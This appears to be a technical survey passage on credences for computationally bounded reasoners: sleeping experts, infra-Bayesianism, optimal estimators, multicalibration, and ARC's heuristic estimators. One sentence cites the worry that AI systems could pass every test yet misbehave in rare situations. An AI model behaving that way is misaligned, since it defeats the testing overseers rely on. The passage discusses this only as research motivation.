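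The timing of the decision to abstain matters even more. In the method of Freund and colleagues, each specialist must predict or abstain before the outcome is known. Suppose a hypothesis gives 0.99 to heads on every toss of a fair coin, and its supporters may withdraw it from any round after seeing the result. If ten of 20 tosses come up heads, they keep those ten and discard the rest, and its odds against the fair-coin hypothesis rise by a factor of about 930. If all 20 tosses had counted, its odds would have fallen by a factor of about $10^{14}$.

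Applied strictly, though, this rule also discards good evidence. The program $H$ was written out in full before the first outcome, so its predictions for the first 20 rounds, once computed, test it as well as new ones would. It seems fair to score them late if the hypothesis was complete beforehand and all the skipped rounds count. If $H$ gave 0.99 to all 20 outcomes, its odds rise by a factor of 6.7. If it got one wrong, they fall to about a fifteenth of their previous value. Late scoring changes the credence in $H$ but does not recover any of the mixture's losses, because the predictions were not available when they were needed.

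If a hypothesis's predictions always come too late, it never gets tested, and $H$ keeps its 5% weight forever. The bound still holds, but it covers only rounds in which $H$ predicts, and there are none. Removing 1% of a hypothesis's weight for each round it misses would cut the weight by a factor of about 23,000 over 1,000 such rounds. But this is the speed prior's penalty for running time again, and it applies equally to true and false hypotheses. It is better to report both the weight and the number of rounds in which the hypothesis predicted, because a weight of 5% after a thousand predictions calls for a different decision about what to compute next than the same weight after none.

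### A rule for half of the bits

The hypotheses discussed so far make no prediction until someone finishes computing them. Other hypotheses make no predictions about part of the world, however long anyone computes. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, gives the example of a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it. The other bits can be anything, including a sequence that no computer could produce. A good forecaster should still learn the rule for the repeated bits.

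An ordinary Bayesian mixture has difficulty learning a pattern that covers only some of the bits, because each of its hypotheses has to give probabilities for every bit. The mixture can contain "every second bit is a copy" only together with some account of the other bits, and all the available accounts may be wrong. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) showed that Solomonoff induction does learn such partial patterns if one rescales its predictions so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1. Without the rescaling, it can fail even on very simple ones.

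Even with the rescaling, the mixture can learn slowly. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove that for repeated bits, the probability the mixture gives to the wrong value tends to zero, but its sum over the whole sequence can be infinite. The sequences that cause this are uncomputable, and every computable distribution gives the set of them probability zero. A specialist that is awake only for the repeated bits and predicts them with certainty avoids the problem. Its own loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss on those bits, and therefore its total error, is at most $\ln(1/w)$ regardless of the free bits.

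A specialist can be treated as a Bayesian hypothesis if it can look up the mixture's own forecast. It then follows its rule where it has one and copies the mixture elsewhere, which has the same effect as abstaining. But the mixture's forecast depends on all the hypotheses, including this one. Chiang and Wyeth, in *Sleeping Experts in the Reflective Solomonoff Prior*, avoid this circularity with a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device, and answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses the same device to show that the mixture can compete with any computable partial model, though with some extra loss that depends on the length of the model's description. No real computer has such an oracle, so the result mainly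 shows that abstention is compatible with Bayesian reasoning.

Kosoy's own solution represents an incomplete hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions that obey its rule. The set must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. For the repeated bits, the set contains every distribution that makes the copies certain, whatever probabilities it assigns to the free bits.

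Kosoy proves that for any list of such sets, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every set on the list that contains the true distribution. This holds even if an adversary chooses the free bits after seeing the forecasts. The proof uses a betting market like the one in logical induction. Each set has gamblers whose bets are profitable if the set contains the true distribution, and the forecaster chooses prices at which the gamblers as a group make no profit. If the forecasts did not converge to a correct set, its gamblers' wealth would grow without limit, which the prices prevent.

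Sets of distributions can express more than sleeping can. A hypothesis might claim only that the next number is odd. Or it might claim that each of three possible readings has a probability of at least 0.1, as it would if a faulty sensor gave a random reading 30% of the time. A set can also represent a half-computed theory. Newton's law in 1747 could be the set of all distributions that agree with what astronomers had reliably derived from it, with the apogee left open. Each further calculation would shrink the set. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence for the forecasts, and Kosoy does not address how much computation they require.

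### Deciding by the worst case

A set of distributions does not by itself determine how to act. Kosoy and Alex Appel have developed a theory of decisions based on such sets, called infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because they consider only hypotheses they can compute. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over convex sets of distributions. Such a set can fix half of the bits at zero and leave the other half completely open.

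The agent judges each option by its expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. Suppose the set allows any probability between 0.3 and 0.45 for some event, and a ticket pays £1 if the event happens. At a price of 35p, the agent would expect to lose 5p in the worst case by buying the ticket and 10p by selling it, so it does neither. It buys only below 30p and sells only above 45p. In the example of the bits, it would pay almost £1 for a ticket on a zero in the predictable half, and nothing for any ticket on the other half.

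When there are several sets, the agent averages their worst cases, weighted by the prior. A hypothesis that permits anything then has more influence than a sleeping specialist. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.5 to "the next bit is certainly 1" and 0.5 to a set that permits everything, and it can spend 60p on a ticket that pays £1 if the next bit is 1. The first hypothesis implies a gain of 40p and the second a worst-case loss of 60p, so the average is a loss of 10p and the agent refuses. An agent using a mixture of specialists would ignore the second hypothesis and pay up to £1.

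Which behaviour is better depends on the stakes. If an uncomputed theory might imply that a bridge will collapse, it makes sense to count it against crossing even though it predicts nothing yet. But anyone can invent theories that rule nothing out, and an agent that gives them much weight will turn down many good bets. Worst-case reasoning also complicates learning. Kosoy explains in the interview that if the agent simply updates every distribution in its set, it may reject a plan it rightly preferred beforehand. Avoiding this requires more general mathematical objects than sets of distributions.

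### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Hypotheses are also harder to test when they recommend actions. A reasoner can check a specialist's prediction of a bit by observing the bit, but it can't find out how good a recommended action is unless someone takes it. A reasoner that starts out sceptical could therefore ignore excellent recommendations forever and never discover its mistake.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard for agents in this position. In each round the agent chooses one of several options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also states an estimate of the reward it will get. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

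- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit.

The second condition requires the agent to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps outbidding it, and lets the agent keep rejecting such a hypothesis only if the hypothesis's promises keep proving false.

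The main example uses binary digits of pi. In round $t$, the agent can take either a ticket that pays 1 if the digit in position $2^t$ is a one and 0 otherwise, or a known sum $x_t$. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly $x_t$. It always keeps this promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, it cannot systematically pick bad rounds for its tests, so the ticket pays about 0.5 on average, more than the hypothesis promised. The same argument works for 0.499 and for promises still closer to 0.5, so the estimate must approach at least the larger of 0.5 and $x_t$. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average. It must therefore take the ticket when $x_t$ is below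 0.5 and the known sum when $x_t$ is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of the rounds where the choice makes a real difference.

The general theorem covers any series of options whose payoffs are pseudorandom in much the same sense as in logical induction, except that the mean payoff $\mu_t$ may vary from round to round. If a fast program can calculate the means, the agent's average reward is eventually at least the average of the $\mu_t$. The agent learns to value a lottery at its expected payoff when it cannot predict the results, even if every result is a fixed mathematical fact.

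Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent from a series of auctions. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, up to the smaller of the amount they have promised and their wealth. The winner pays its bid, determines the agent's choice and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much go broke, but each receives a small allowance every round. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so even a bankrupt one can eventually afford another test. The total paid out per round shrinks to zero, so the average loss from these tests becomes negligible in the long run.

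The method needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and far less than logical induction. However, it does not force a hypothesis to make predictions. A hypothesis that promises nothing never outbids the agent, so the agent never has to test it. A program like C is too slow to belong to the class, but a fast hypothesis can promise nothing until someone finishes running C and then start bidding based on the results.

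A hypothesis that is tested infinitely often may still be tested very rarely. In the example that Oesterheld and colleagues give, hypothesis number $i$ receives an allowance of $1/(i^2 n)$ in round $n$. With no other income, the tenth hypothesis would need more than $10^{43}$ rounds to accumulate enough to back a promise of the full reward. Larger allowances would let it be tested sooner, but the agent would then follow bad advice in more of its early rounds.

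## Credences whose errors no fast test can find

A reasoner is easier to judge when it answers many questions of the same kind. We can then check whether any quick calculation could have predicted the errors in a large batch of its credences. If none could, the credences are as good as that amount of computing allows, even if many are far from the truth.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy 2016; later version with Alex Appel) introduces this standard with a bet about a licence plate. A car passes with the number 7614829, and a friend who is only guessing offers ten to one that the number is not prime. There is no time to test whether it is. About one in 16 numbers of that size is prime, but this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Ruling out those divisors multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, which gives about 22% in Kosoy's rough calculation. At ten to one the bet is worth taking,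 although it loses because the number is 271 × 28,099.

About 24% of seven-digit numbers that pass the same three checks are prime, so 22% was nearly right for numbers of that kind. We can't judge the credence from this plate alone, since its number is either prime or not. Anyone who wants to do much better has to calculate more.

### The best estimate on a budget

Kosoy calls the general setting a distributional estimation problem. It consists of a probability distribution over questions of each size $k$, and a function $f$ that gives the right answer to each question, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no. An estimator $P$ is a program that reads a question and returns a number in time polynomial in $k$. It is optimal if, for every other such program $Q$,

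$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P-f)^2\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[(Q-f)^2\big]+\varepsilon(k),$$

where the averages are over questions of size $k$ and the margin $\varepsilon(k)$ becomes negligible as $k$ grows. (Primality has a polynomial-time algorithm, so the licence plate would need a tighter budget than this.)

We can also state the condition in terms of tests. A test $S$ is any fast program that reads the question and the estimate and returns a number between −1 and 1. If the errors had a correlation $c=\mathbb{E}[(f-P)S]$ with some test, adding $cS$ to the estimate would lower the mean squared error by at least $c^2$, and the amended program would still be fast. So if the mean squared error of $P$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best a fast program can achieve, no test can have a correlation much above $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with the errors of $P$. Kosoy proves this under mild conditions, and also proves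 the converse, that an estimator is optimal if its errors are uncorrelated with every fast test.

Calibration follows from one kind of test, which returns 1 when the estimate lies in a given range, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and 0 otherwise. If the errors are uncorrelated with that test, the answer is yes for about 70% to 80% of the questions with estimates in that range. The guarantee is weaker for estimates that $P$ seldom gives. Optimal estimates also approximately obey the ordinary rules of probability: estimates for mutually exclusive events add up, and a conditional estimate is a ratio of two unconditional ones.

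For some questions, the best fast estimate is 0.5 every time. One example uses a one-way function (easy to compute but hard to reverse) that gives each input a different output. Someone picks two random bit strings, $x$ and $y$, publishes $y$ and the function's output on $x$, and asks whether the number of places where both strings have a one is odd. The published information determines the answer, but no fast program can guess it noticeably better than chance.

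### When there is a best estimate

Two estimators that pass every fast test must nearly agree. Their difference, $P-Q$, is itself a fast test, so it is uncorrelated with the errors of both. Subtracting one correlation from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P-Q)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(P-f)(P-Q)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(Q-f)(P-Q)\big]\approx 0.$$

So for a given distribution and budget, there is essentially one right set of credences, at least on average. But the right credences change with the distribution. If a cryptographer had made the number 7614829 by multiplying two large primes, a credence of 22% would have been far too high. We can't tell from the number alone which collection of questions it came from.

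Whether an optimal estimator exists depends on the problem and on what help the program is allowed. Kosoy shows that one exists for every problem if the program receives a short string of advice for each question size and time budget. The advice is the best short program for that case. There may be no way to find that program, which limits the result's usefulness.

The more useful theorem covers problems where one can quickly generate questions together with their answers. The estimator generates practice questions, runs every short program on them for a limited time, and uses the one with the smallest squared error on the real question. The puzzle about $x$ and $y$ qualifies because whoever picks $x$ and $y$ can immediately work out the answer. The Bayesian networks discussed earlier also qualify. Sampling each variable after its parents generates imaginary patients whose disease and symptoms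 are both known, even though inferring the disease from the symptoms is NP-hard. The search is impractical, since a billion steps cover only programs of up to about 30 bits, but it shows that a hard inference problem can have a well-defined best fast answer.

Some problems have no optimal estimator that works without advice. Suppose there is just one question of each size $k$, such as whether the binary digit of pi in position $2^k$ is a one. At each digit, either the program that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" has no error. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as both at every large $k$, so it would have to compute the digits. If no fast program can compute them, no such estimator exists. Logical inductors and the bidding agents of the previous section can settle on 0.5 here because they compete with their rivals over the whole series rather than at each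 digit.

### Groups that a quick calculation can pick out

Computer scientists studying fairness arrived at a similar standard. Suppose that 30% of the people in a community would repay a loan, and a bank's program assigns each of them a 0.3 chance of repaying. The program is calibrated for the community, but it underrates the most reliable members. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose a stronger condition called multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a given list. Of the people in each group who receive a prediction of 0.3, about 30% must repay, and likewise for every other value. The groups may overlap, and the list can include every large enough group that a computation of a given size could pick out from the bank's data.

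The computation must pick out the group without access to the outcomes, because anyone who knows them can assemble a group that did better than predicted just by choosing the cases that turned out well.

A multicalibrated predictor can be built as a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates, that is not much larger than the circuits that pick out the groups. If those circuits have $s$ gates, each group contains at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population, and predictions may be off by up to $\alpha$, then a predictor with on the order of $s/(\alpha^4\gamma)$ gates is enough. This number does not depend on the complexity of whatever determines who repays.

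Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, recast the idea as a test of whether outcomes are real. A test $A$ receives a case $i$ with an outcome, and either accepts or rejects the pair. The outcome is either what actually happened or the result of tossing a coin weighted by the prediction $p(i)$. The predictor passes if, for every test in some class, the probability of acceptance is nearly the same either way:

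$$\big|\Pr[A\text{ accepts a real outcome}]-\Pr[A\text{ accepts an invented one}]\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

If the tests may also use the prediction $p(i)$, this is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. Otherwise, it is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a weaker condition that requires only each group's average prediction to match its average outcome. Complexity theorists had the idea before it had this name, in a result called the regularity lemma, as *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) recounts.

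### The correction loop

Dwork and colleagues build such a predictor by starting with 0.5 for every case and repairing it whenever a test catches it out.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5 chance of rain every day. Air pressure is falling on 40% of days. The true chance of rain is 0.7 on those days and 0.5 on the others. Consider the test that accepts a day if the pressure was falling and it rained. It accepts real days with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and invented ones with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The difference, $\Delta$, is 0.08. The loop raises the forecast for days with falling pressure by $\Delta/2$, to 0.54, and runs the tests again. If differences up to 0.01 are allowed, it stops after ten corrections with a forecast of about 0.68 for those days. A first step five times as large would have reached 0.7 immediately, but the same rule has to work for every test.

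In general, let $\delta(i)=A(i,1)-A(i,0)$, where $A$ is 1 if the test accepts and 0 if it rejects. This is the direction in which the predictions need to move. The correction is

$$p(i)\;\longmapsto\;p(i)+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\,\delta(i),$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here $\Delta$ is the test's probability of accepting real outcomes minus its probability of accepting invented ones, so it can be negative.

The loop can't go on forever, because every correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities $p^*$. Real and invented outcomes differ only in how often they are ones, which means that $\Delta=\mathbb{E}[(p^*-p)\,\delta]$. The mean squared distance between $p$ and $p^*$ therefore falls by at least

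$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p)\,\delta\big]-\tfrac{\Delta^2}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2\big]\;\ge\;\Delta^2-\tfrac{\Delta^2}{4}=\tfrac34\Delta^2.$$

In the example, the squared distance falls from 0.016 to about 0.010 at the first step. This drop of 0.0058 is more than the 0.0048 that the formula guarantees. If the initial forecasts are all 0.5, the squared distance starts at no more than 1/4, and it can't go below zero. Since the loop makes a correction only when $\Delta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, it makes at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ corrections. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ that is 133, whatever the truth is. Correcting one group can make the forecasts worse for another that overlaps with it, so the loop may have to return to a group it has already corrected, but the total squared distance still falls with each correction.

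The argument assumes that someone can find a failing test whenever one exists. Trying every test works for a short list but quickly becomes impossible as the list grows. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that achieving multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does somewhat better than guessing, even if no rule in the class is perfect. So a small, fast predictor always exists, but finding it may take a very long time.

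### How closely the tests may look

The computation needed to pass also depends on what the tests can access. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board checking a program that predicts five-year survival. The board may see only the patients and their outcomes, or it may also see the program's predictions for those patients. In either case, a predictor with on the order of $s/\varepsilon^2$ gates can pass every test with $s$ gates. As in logical induction, the reasoner has to compute more than its tests do, but here only by a fixed factor for a given $\varepsilon$.

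The program may have to be much larger if the board can also ask for predictions about patients it chooses. A test can then use the program's answers to easy questions to check its answers to harder ones, then use those to check still harder ones. A program that passes all such tests may have to solve problems that none of the tests could solve unaided. The known construction produces a program whose size grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon^2$. Dwork and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture about counting problems on networks is correct, no program size that is a fixed polynomial in the tests' size and $1/\varepsilon$ would always be enough. They conclude that courts using risk scores should give auditors at least this kind of access, because it makes the tests much stronger.

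Recent work has also clarified where a bounded reasoner's remaining uncertainty lies. If every fast program gets at least 10% of some set of yes-or-no questions wrong, a theorem called the hardcore lemma implies that about 20% of the questions form a core on which no fast program does noticeably better than guessing. Guessing gets half of the core wrong, which accounts for the 10%. The theorem requires the full set of questions to be hard for programs larger than the ones that fail on the core. In the proof through multicalibration, they must be larger by a factor on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^{12}\delta^6)$, where $\delta$ is the error rate and $\varepsilon$ the permitted advantage over guessing. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) reduces this factor to $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ by combining multiaccuracy with calibration over the whole population. When both quantities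 are 0.1, this lowers the factor from $10^{18}$ to $10^4$, ignoring constants. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) uses a similar combination to prove a hardcore lemma for questions with more than two possible answers.

### Credence in a whole theory

Forecasts may reveal very little about which theory is true. Until somebody finds the seed, a forecaster who is sure that a pseudorandom generator produced the bits (hypothesis G) and one who thinks the stream is random both assign a probability of 0.5 to each bit. Both pass every fast test, however strongly the bits in fact favour G. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that one can learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection will expose. G is never penalized for being uncomputed under this standard, because only forecasts are scored.

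Judging outputs one at a time misses some errors that judging them together would catch. Under hypothesis J, all of a machine's outputs depend on one remote digit of pi. Given a thousand such machines, each with its own digit, a forecast of 0.5 for every output passes any test that examines a single output. Comparing two outputs from the same machine would show that they match 82% of the time, not 50%. Treating a whole block of outputs as a single outcome can catch this error, although larger blocks do not help with G. This approach needs a version of the theory for outcomes more complicated than yes or no. *Defensive Generation* (2026) develops one for outcomes with many components that arrive over time, and its algorithms can handle infinitely many tests.

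Often only the forecasts matter. A bank that will make many loans needs to know how much money each lending policy would lose, and it can calculate this correctly if no test in a suitable class can tell its predictions from real outcomes. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that this property, called loss outcome indistinguishability, is equivalent in power to multiaccuracy plus overall calibration. Choosing a good policy requires less than estimating its losses correctly. An omnipredictor lets people with different aims each do about as well as the best rule in some comparison class, and the same paper proves that its predictions need not be right on average. Good decisions are therefore weak evidence that the credences behind them were sound.

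Forecasts are not enough when conditions change. Clairaut could have fitted his extra term so that his law and Newton's, correctly calculated, gave the same motion for the Moon's apogee. No test on the apogee would then separate them. But the extra term grows faster than the inverse square as distance shrinks, so the two laws' predictions would differ much more for bodies close to the Earth. The forecasts also don't help someone decide whether to spend a year looking for the generator's seed, because the value of the search depends on the credence in G itself.

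One could try to get that credence by asking which theory is true of each stream in a large collection, where half the streams come from generators with random seeds and half from coins. Such streams are easy to produce with their labels, so Kosoy's theorem about practice questions applies. If the generator is good, the best fast estimate of the probability that a stream came from a generator is 0.5 for every stream, which is the proportion of generator streams in the collection. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that a bounded reasoner should keep roughly the credence in G it started with.

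That approach needs a population of theories with known frequencies, and Newton's law did not come from one. An astronomer in 1747 might have asked how often first approximations in celestial mechanics are badly wrong, but the Moon's nodes and apogee would have suggested opposite answers. Squared error also does little to protect unlikely theories. Its penalty for a confident mistake is at most 1, so an estimator could give zero credence to a kind of theory that is true once in a billion cases with hardly any change in its average error. Logarithmic loss would make the penalty for that mistake infinite. Kosoy notes that an optimal estimate of 0 does not guarantee that the answer is no, and that a logarithmic error function might fix this but creates other difficulties.

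## Heuristic arguments: estimating a computation without running it

Number theorists often estimate quantities that they cannot compute. They do this one problem at a time, without a set of similar questions to check their errors against. Suppose we want to know how many primes there are between $e^N$ and $e^N+1000N$, where $N$ is a billion. The first of these numbers has over 400 million digits, so counting the primes is impractical. Near a number $x$, about one integer in $\ln x$ is prime. Here that is one in a billion, and the range contains a thousand billion integers, so it should contain about 1,000 primes. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They are quite confident that the true number is between 500 and 2,000, unless the primes have some undiscovered regularity, though a proof might need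 an impossibly long calculation.

Mathematicians call this a heuristic argument. A bounded reasoner could try the same with a hypothesis that takes too much computation to run, by reading the program and estimating from its structure how likely it was to produce the data.

### Independent until shown otherwise

Most of these arguments rely on what Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the presumption of independence. If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how A and B are related, we multiply:

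$$\mathbb{P}(A\wedge B)\approx\mathbb{P}(A)\,\mathbb{P}(B)$$

If we later notice a connection, we revise the estimate. The mathematician Terence Tao described this rule in 2012. Christiano, Neyman and Xu, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, want to make it precise enough for a computer to apply.

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about $1/(\ln x)^2$. This gives about 1.2 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, and the actual number is four. The estimates add up to infinity over all the integers, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes.

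The count in a short range can differ from the estimate by chance, as it does here. A worse possibility is that the argument missed something. For example, the same reasoning gives just as many pairs of primes that differ by one, and infinitely many of them with probability 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3 because one of any two consecutive integers is even. The known corrections for twin primes are smaller. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similar facts about other divisors lower the estimate, leaving it about 30% above the simple one. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in such an argument measure only the uncertainty from chance, not the possibility that someone will find a mistake of this kind.

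The method applies widely. They took a random sample of the 105 unsolved problems in number theory that Wikipedia lists, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this sort for more than three quarters of the list. They add that, without a formal standard, nobody knows how often one could argue just as convincingly for a false statement.

### What goes in and what comes out

A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$, and returns a number, $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)$, as its best guess of the value of $Y$. It always returns an estimate, whereas a proof checker given an invalid proof does not establish whether the statement is true. The estimator does not look for arguments itself, so the quality of its guess depends on the quality of the arguments it receives.

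For example, let $Y$ be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. With no information about the digits, we estimate each as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate of $Y$ is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits are proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

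An argument can also change an estimate by showing that conditions are related. Suppose a statement is true exactly when $k$ apparently unrelated conditions all hold, each with probability 1/2. The estimate is $2^{-k}$, but it should roughly double if someone shows that two of the conditions almost always agree.

Christiano and colleagues ask for the following:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
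- Estimates add up: the estimate of $2X+3Y$, for example, is twice the estimate of $X$ plus three times the estimate of $Y$.
- Anyone with a proof that $X\ge 0$ can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference, and neither does repeating or reordering the relevant ones.
- If no argument gives a reason to think $X$ and $Y$ are related, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of their estimates.

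They know of no estimator that meets all these conditions, and simple rules fail to. One simple rule is to take the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. The four products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ must add up to 1, but the midpoint rule estimates each at 1/2, so its estimates add up to 2. Presuming independence gives an estimate of 1/4 for each product.

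Even an ideal estimator can become less accurate when it receives a valid argument. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose the estimate of their sum starts at 0. A proof that $A=1$ moves the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, so the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually use this to mislead the estimator, just as true theorems could mislead Demski's reasoner.

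A logical inductor, by contrast, would not change its probability for the twin prime conjecture when it first encountered the heuristic argument for it. It would learn to rely on such arguments only after they had predicted many other results correctly.

### A shared input

The simplest setting for testing these ideas is a circuit of logic gates with random input bits, where the task is to estimate the probability that the circuit outputs a 1. If the circuit encodes a formula, this probability is the fraction of assignments that make the formula true. Inference in Bayesian networks is hard because it can require computing this fraction.

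The crudest estimator goes through the circuit gate by gate and treats the inputs to each gate as independent. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, two AND gates feed a final gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. Each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so the estimate is

$$2\times\tfrac38\times\tfrac58=\tfrac{30}{64}\approx0.47.$$

The correct answer is 0.25, because the two AND gates share an input and agree more often than independent gates would. An estimator that tracked the gates' joint behaviour would get this right. Christiano and colleagues describe one that accepts advice about which correlations to track, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

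### A hundred ones in a row

The usual way to estimate an average without computing it in full is to run the program on random inputs. Heuristic estimation differs from this in what it concludes about inputs that nobody has tried. An example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* makes the difference plain. A program takes $n$ bits as input, and a quick argument, which reveals nothing else about its structure, suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets a 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A heuristic estimator returns

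$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$

because it counts the hundred known outputs and has no structural reason to change its estimate for the rest. If the program really does always output 1, the Alignment Research Center expects that some short argument explains why, but the estimator cannot return 1 until it receives that argument.

This would be a bad rule for forming credences. If 5% or more of the outputs were something other than 1, a hundred randomly chosen inputs would all give a 1 less than 0.6% of the time. Anyone who has seen the hundred outputs should therefore believe that most of the others are ones too. The rule is meant to make an estimate depend only on reasons that someone has found. Its proponents worry about AI systems that behave well on every test but badly in some rare situation, where a clean test record would be misleading.

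### The signs of the Liouville function

In other cases, ignoring the sample gives a much better estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of estimating the average of the Liouville function, $\lambda(i)$, over the integers from 1 to $2^{30}$, about a billion. The function is $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors, counted with repetition, and $-1$ if it has an odd number. The signs of its first ten values are $+,-,-,+,-,+,-,-,+,+$.

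Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find 520 plus signs and 480 minus signs. Sampling estimates the average sign as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A heuristic estimator starts at 0, presuming that both signs are equally common and that the signs of different numbers are unrelated. Each sign it checks then changes the estimate by only $1/2^{30}$, so the final estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about $2^{-15}$, or 0.00003, away from zero, while an average over 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03. Answering "zero" without checking anything is therefore about a thousand times more accurate, and sampling would need around a billion samples to do as well.

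Number theory supports part of this reasoning. Let $L(N)$ be the sum of the first $N$ signs. The prime number theorem, which mathematicians proved in 1896, is equivalent to

$$\frac{L(N)}{N}\to0,$$

so plus and minus signs balance in the long run, though perhaps very slowly. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a much stronger bound. For every $\delta>0$ there is a constant $C_\delta$ with

$$|L(N)|\le C_\delta\,N^{1/2+\delta}.$$

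Random signs would give sums of about $N^{1/2}$, so this is almost as much cancellation as they would produce. The bound is now a theorem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, in a computer-checkable language, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

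Neither theorem makes the individual signs independent. The Alignment Research Center wrote that the lack of correlation would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, but the hypothesis bounds only the total of the signs. Some signs determine others, because doubling a number adds one prime factor, so $\lambda(2i)=-\lambda(i)$ for every $i$. A separate conjecture, by Sarvadaman Chowla, addresses whether neighbouring signs such as $\lambda(i)$ and $\lambda(i+1)$ are correlated on average.

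The doubling rule shows how an argument can revise an estimate. The number 400,000,000 has 18 prime factors, so checking it raises the estimate by $1/2^{30}$. Applying the rule then shows that the sign of 800,000,000 is $-1$, which lowers the estimate by the same amount. The next double is out of range, so the rule changes nothing further and the estimate is back at its original value.

### Errors an estimator could have predicted

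The 2024 study by Christiano and colleagues added a further demand, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could, it should have corrected them already. One version of the demand is called iterated estimation. For any set of arguments $\Pi$ and any smaller set $\Pi'$ within it,

$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\big)=\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi').$$

In the square-root example, an estimator with no proofs should expect its estimate after the first proof to be 90, the same as its current estimate. Logical inductors approximately meet a similar condition. The study also requires the estimator to expect the error in each estimate to be uncorrelated with its other estimates. Otherwise, it could improve that estimate by adding a multiple of one of the others.

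These conditions are hard to use in a search for a good estimator. They concern the estimator's guesses about its own output, and a programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by treating every expression of the form $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)$ as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an external standard, which they call accuracy. It requires the errors of an estimator $f$ to be uncorrelated with some chosen predictor $X$ over a known distribution of problems:

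$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(Y))\,X\big]=0.$$

This closely resembles the requirement that no fast test should find a pattern in a reasoner's errors.

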